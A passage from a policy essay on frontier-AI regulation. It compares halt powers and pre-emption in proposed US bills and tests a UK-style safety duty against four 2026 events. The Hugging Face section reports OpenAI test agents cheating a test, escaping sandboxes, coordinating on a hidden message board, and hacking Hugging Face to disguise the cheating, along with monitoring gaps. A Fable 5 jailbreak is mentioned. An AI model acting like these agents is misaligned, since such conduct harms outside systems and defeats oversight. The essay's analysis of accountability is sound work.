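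Alternatively, "imminent" could mean that the disaster itself must be close. The chance of an attack is only about 1 in 8,100 during a 45-day provisional order and 1 in 4,100 during a 90-day final one, which seems too low to be an emergency. A court might well prefer this reading because it gives "imminent" a purpose and fits a section about emergency orders. US courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the Secretary could not settle the question alone.

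#### Under Anthropic's draft

The model would almost certainly stay on the market, even though it again meets the thresholds for harm and cause. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the risk was imminent, and the developer would answer that there was a 99.9% chance of no attack this year. Even if Commerce won that argument, it would have to show that nothing short of a halt would work, and the court would have to consider the loss of $5 billion in benefits.

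A model could pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of an attack for years, and Commerce might never be able to prove that an attack was imminent. If ten such models ran for ten years, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be about 9.5%.

Both proposals would work better against a more immediate threat. Suppose investigators found that a group had grown the pathogen and still needed the model's help to release it within a month. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that afternoon, and a judge would probably grant Commerce's request. This power is useful, but it would cover only a small part of what an intolerable-risk duty is for.

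### Pre-emption

Both texts would also pre-empt, or override, some state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this restriction was aimed at.

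A plain ban on releasing dangerous models does not seem to fall within any of the three areas. If it doesn't, a state could still pass something like SB 1047's central clause, but could not require the audits and reports that would help it find violations. Anthropic's draft would restrict states further, since Hashim says it is meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department refused to act, no state could act in its place.

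The draft's pre-emption language is awkward for Anthropic, which wrote in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, argued that the draft did not meet this condition and was in places weaker than existing state laws. Cimino conceded that the company needed to revise the language. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

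Supporters of pre-emption generally argue that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that conflicting state requirements could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a real burden for a small business, but a weak objection to safety rules that apply to perhaps a dozen very rich developers. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, supported federal responsibility for catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed broad pre-emption.

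### OpenAI, the Senate and the White House

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition for selling to the government. None of these is a power to halt a model. The Institute mainly criticizes the requirements for depending on test methods and measurements that do not yet exist, which lawmakers would have to create first. An emergency power has the same difficulty, but it can start with whatever evidence is available.

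Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Little is public about its terms. For now, the draft's bipartisan support matters more, because a bill will need votes from both parties.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a set of promises with no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, compares it to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts with the kind of access employees have. Such evaluators might notice a danger early,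 but under the accord nobody could force a company to act on their warning.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that they will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

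The FRONTIER Act will expire when the present Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that turns pre-emption into a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outlet's companion article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state ban on releasing a model would clearly qualify, but a state law requiring a different kind of audit might be harder to judge.

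Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to revise its draft before the election. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed considerably stronger rules. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), models would be independently tested and the government could block those "deemed unsafe", apparently without a requirement that the danger be imminent. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before developing it further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The advantage of a waiting period is that nobody has to prove an emergency, but a fixed delay would treat safe and dangerous models alike. The proposal is still an outline,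 and "unsafe", like "intolerable", needs a definition.

Some Democrats and their allies want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Stanton (2026) expects the White House to be unenthusiastic about a Democratic bill in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so a law that lets the government halt a model will probably need either Trump's consent or substantial Republican support.

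## Four events of 2026 tested against the duty

In 2026 the United States had no ban on dangerous models in force and no statutory power to halt one, so companies and officials dealt with that year's events by other means. Anthropic withheld a model, the US government forced the suspension of two others, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and OpenAI released a model it had rated at its own highest danger level for hacking. In the comparisons below, a hypothetical regulator enforces the 2025 duty, can serve notices and has jurisdiction over the developer. A British regulator would often lack that jurisdiction.

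### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. In testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic counted thousands of such flaws across critical infrastructure. Because this ability can help criminals break into software as well as help defenders repair it, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mainly ones that maintain important software. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, it restricted them to cybersecurity work and committed $100 million in free usage.

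Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgment that wide access could help attackers. That was a sensible reason, but Anthropic had never made it a written standard. The company states in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy has no cyber threshold, and under it Anthropic rated the model's catastrophic risk as low.

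The "low" rating also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy uses the word only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For legal purposes the company uses a much lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage. A wave of hacking could cause $1 billion in damage and still fall far short of the policy's definition.

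Anthropic was open about the weakness of its evidence. The model scored so highly on many objective tests that the company could no longer learn much from them, and staff had to rely more on trends and colleagues' impressions. Late in the process, staff also found oversights that could have led them to underestimate the model. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested it too, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

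The duty would not have changed the decision to withhold the model, because a company that keeps a dangerous product off the market is complying. It would have mattered earlier, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. They began after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first such review Anthropic had held. A regulator could have asked why one day was enough, especially since early versions later took a few actions that the company itself calls problematic.

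Ritchie complains that American executives chose who received the model after talking to firms such as Microsoft and Apple. AISI tested the model, but the British government had no formal influence over the rollout. Ritchie thinks a regulator accountable to Parliament should have made the choice. His complaint is reasonable, but a safety duty wouldn't fix the problem. The regulator could stop a company from supplying a model, but couldn't force it to supply one to a British bank. At most, the regulator might require the developer to report the flaws its model had found to the people who could fix them.

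### The US government stops two models

By June, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a model built on Mythos with safeguards over its hacking abilities. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

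The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, noted reports that Amazon had told the administration about it and that the White House was worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak.

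The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Under the conditions DW lists, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of reimposing the controls.

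This time a public authority judged the risk, but it published no standard. It did not have to show how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, or whether these two models were more dangerous than competing models. Nationality is also a strange measure of danger, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

The secrecy made the motive for the June order impossible to check. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a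 security researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic because it had advertised its product as too dangerous to release.

A regulator enforcing the duty would have started by reproducing the jailbreak, measuring what it unlocked and trying the same requests on other models. If Anthropic's account is right, the proper response was an improvement notice requiring the company to block the technique while Fable 5 stayed on sale. If the jailbreak gave users access to most of Mythos's abilities, a prohibition notice that same evening would have been defensible, provided it came with reasons and a right of appeal.

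The comparison with GPT-5.5 would be only a partial defence. It is a good argument against singling out one company, but an ability that is intolerable in one product is also intolerable in the other, so the regulator should investigate both.

In its statement, Anthropic said it suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. A duty that required unbreakable safeguards would therefore forbid every frontier model with dangerous underlying abilities. The regulator would have to decide how many of those abilities a narrow safeguard failure may expose, and how quickly the developer must detect and fix it.

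In Britain, the duty would have given ministers or a regulator a way to make their own decision about Fable 5, but it would not have brought the model back after Washington removed it.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no internet access, but they got out, exchanged information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part.

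Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the findings of two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who studied the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce the test's answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make the answers look honestly earned. OpenAI says its own version of the test never checked whether they were.

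The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

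OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after an outage, and later rebuild the affected service |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
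| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI therefore found out that it was responsible nine days after the break-in began, and more than seven weeks after agents were first seen outside their limits. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent using it in May.

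### A hypothetical enforcement action

If OpenAI had run these tests in London with the duty in force, it would have had to show that the risk was tolerable. Like the 1974 Act, the hypothetical law puts a burden of proof on the company. A breach would bring civil penalties, whereas breaching the general duties of the 1974 Act is a crime.

The case would be entirely about testing. No customer had ever used the model that did most of the damage, so a law that applied only from release would give the regulator nothing to enforce. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies this gap in the EU's rules, though the Commission interprets its powers more broadly.

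#### The evidence

Most of the regulator's evidence would come from OpenAI's own reports:

- Staff received two warnings before July and the tests continued.
- The company did not apply many of the protections it puts on its products. When it later tested the models with the normal ChatGPT setup, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.
- It already had software for monitoring a model's written reasoning and used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
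- During training, it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

OpenAI would find the third point very hard to answer, because a company can't easily call a precaution impracticable when it already uses that precaution elsewhere. Its lawyers would reply that staff improved the monitoring software after the incident, when they knew what to look for, so the July version might have missed more. That is fair, but some monitoring would still have been better than none.

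#### Whether the small harm matters

Nobody died, and Hugging Face lost little. That should not affect whether the duty was breached, because the wrong is exposing people to the risk, as in the Science Museum case.

The limited harm was also partly due to luck. The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it held useful information about the test, and Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital. The regulator should still count what happened as evidence about the size of the risk. The agents were pursuing a narrow aim, and some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. A court setting a penalty should also take the small harm into account.

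#### Intolerable, or only badly managed?

The regulator could try applying HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. Suppose a developer's agents break into outside systems ten times a year (an invented figure). The developer stays within the limit only if each break-in has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing 50 or more people.

| Chance that one break-in kills 50 or more | Annual risk from ten break-ins | Compared with the limit |
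|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 | 50 times over |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | At the limit |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | A twentieth of it |

Nobody knows which row is nearest the truth, so the calculation can't decide the case.

HSE's other test, whether anyone can justifiably rely on the precautions, works better. OpenAI knew by early July that its containment had failed. It rebuilt the service, but agents had escaped again by 8 July. No reasoning monitor was running on these tests, and the company had reduced the models' other safeguards. Continuing under those conditions was intolerable in HSE's sense, even though testing a model's hacking ability is worthwhile and could continue with better isolation and live monitoring.

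A court might disagree, because the proposed duty concerns risks to "society", and a break-in that exposed five datasets does not look much like one. If the law also included the ordinary British duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, the regulator would probably win just by showing that the monitoring was missing. Without that duty, the regulator could lose even after proving serious carelessness.

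#### The notice

To act in time, the regulator would have to hear about the problem. If the law required developers to report any unauthorised access to outside systems, the May sighting would have reached it about six weeks before the breach. It could then have served a prohibition notice on these terms:

1. Stop all hacking tests of the named model, and of models derived from it, that run with reduced safeguards.
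2. Isolate the model's weights and preserve all records of the tests.
3. Resume only when outside specialists have tried and failed to break the isolation, monitoring covers every agent, and someone on duty has the authority to stop a run.
4. Set the system to stop a run automatically after a severe alert.
5. Warn any company whose systems the agents have entered.

OpenAI has since done much of this voluntarily. It quarantined the research model's weights and now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, both during training and during tests that involve tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The notice would mainly have made OpenAI act sooner. Even if the regulator had served it on 27 June, the tests would have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

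The fourth condition requires more than OpenAI had done by August, when fully automatic shutdown was still a goal. California alleges that on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened.

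#### The likely defence

OpenAI would probably first argue that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. This defense is decent for May but weak for July, because by then the company had good reason to expect that agents would look for flaws, even though it could not have predicted each one.

It could also argue that hacking tests protect the public, and that a developer can't learn what a model can do without letting it try. HSE's advice on a business's essential purpose would partly support this, but the tests did not require leaving the agents unmonitored.

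OpenAI has already made a third argument. When California sued, its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. Axios lends him some support, noting that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during tests. But a universal practice may still fall short by HSE's standards, and the regulator should inspect the other laboratories too.

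OpenAI's candour would cause it trouble. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it used "should" instead of "could". A regulator would quote the blog post, and other developers would learn to write more carefully. A sensible law would lower the penalty for a developer that is open about a breach, but would not treat openness as a defence.

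### What officials did without the duty

American officials had no general safety duty to enforce, so they turned to other laws. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala) reports that Alabama issued a subpoena later that month to find out whether the company had broken consumer protection law.

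Some of the criticism assumed a release, even though the main model was internal. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model.

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A month earlier, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when their cybersecurity tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

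California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

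Public nuisance is the closest thing in American law to a duty owed to society. It is a wrong against the community, and the state can ask a court to stop it before the damage gets worse. But judges developed it for things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, so a developer could not use it to work out in advance how securely to isolate a model.

The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, both OpenAI entities, which is tiny for a company of this size. If a court found 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, though the court might count violations differently. The order to change practices and the claim on profits matter much more. News reports up to mid-November describe investigations and a lawsuit over the breach, but no penalty.

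### A model at the Critical level

The breach also delayed OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, while the company reviewed its safety practices. On 26 August OpenAI said that models of this class "may have cyber-critical capabilities" and that it would monitor their reasoning whenever they used tools, including in ordinary internal work. In September it rated Astra Critical, its top cyber level, and began releasing it with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give the model's full abilities only to a small group of testers.

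OpenAI decided both the level and the release. The formal thresholds were a poor guide to what either company did in 2026. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its policy allowed a release, while OpenAI released a model above its highest threshold.

In practice, the two companies did much the same thing. Each sold a version of a dangerous model with safeguards and gave a few chosen users its full abilities. The remaining risk depends mainly on how well the safeguards work, and the June dispute showed how much people can disagree about that.

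A regulator would want a safety case before release. It should cover how OpenAI chose its testers, how it protects the weights from theft, what its own staff may do with the model, and what happens when someone finds a jailbreak. If users discovered two universal jailbreaks a year and OpenAI took three days to close each one, anyone who knew about them would have Critical hacking abilities for six days a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a skilled group could do in three days, which OpenAI would have to estimate and the regulator would have to check.

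OpenAI would point out that defenders can use Astra to find and repair flaws. Unlike revenue or faster programming, repairs reduce the chance of a successful attack, so they belong in the risk estimate. The regulator would also have to consider timing, since an attacker may need only one flaw and a hospital can take months to install an update.

If the estimated risk was not below the limit, the regulator could restrict Astra to the vetted testers until OpenAI had better evidence. The regulator would also have to apply the same test to Astra in September that it applied to Fable 5 in June.

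### Company restraint or a public judge

The companies' defenders can make a respectable case from these events. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model when neither the law nor its own policy required it to. OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and delayed Astra, and it says these steps caused significant costs and delays. The only government intervention among the four events was also the worst explained. Advocates of a public judge have to accept that the government acted as one in June and gave the company no written reasons.

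Ritchie objects to leaving such decisions to companies, even when the results are good. The executives who restricted Mythos answered to their company. If they had chosen differently, people in countries with no say in the decision would have borne much of the risk. He compares AISI to a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and exits.

Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI restricted Astra at the point of release, when customers, journalists and governments were watching. OpenAI's failure in May and June happened inside the company, where nobody else could see it, and the pauses came only after another company had suffered a break-in. The case for a public judge is therefore much stronger for testing and internal use than for a launch that the whole industry is waiting for.

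OpenAI let outsiders investigate afterwards, which few companies would have done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the company removed no information important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But three people had a total of six days on its premises, and the period they covered began on 26 June, a month after staff first saw agents getting out. Forlini says OpenAI's own report leaves out the instructions the company gave the agents. A regulator could have demanded those instructions and the records from May.
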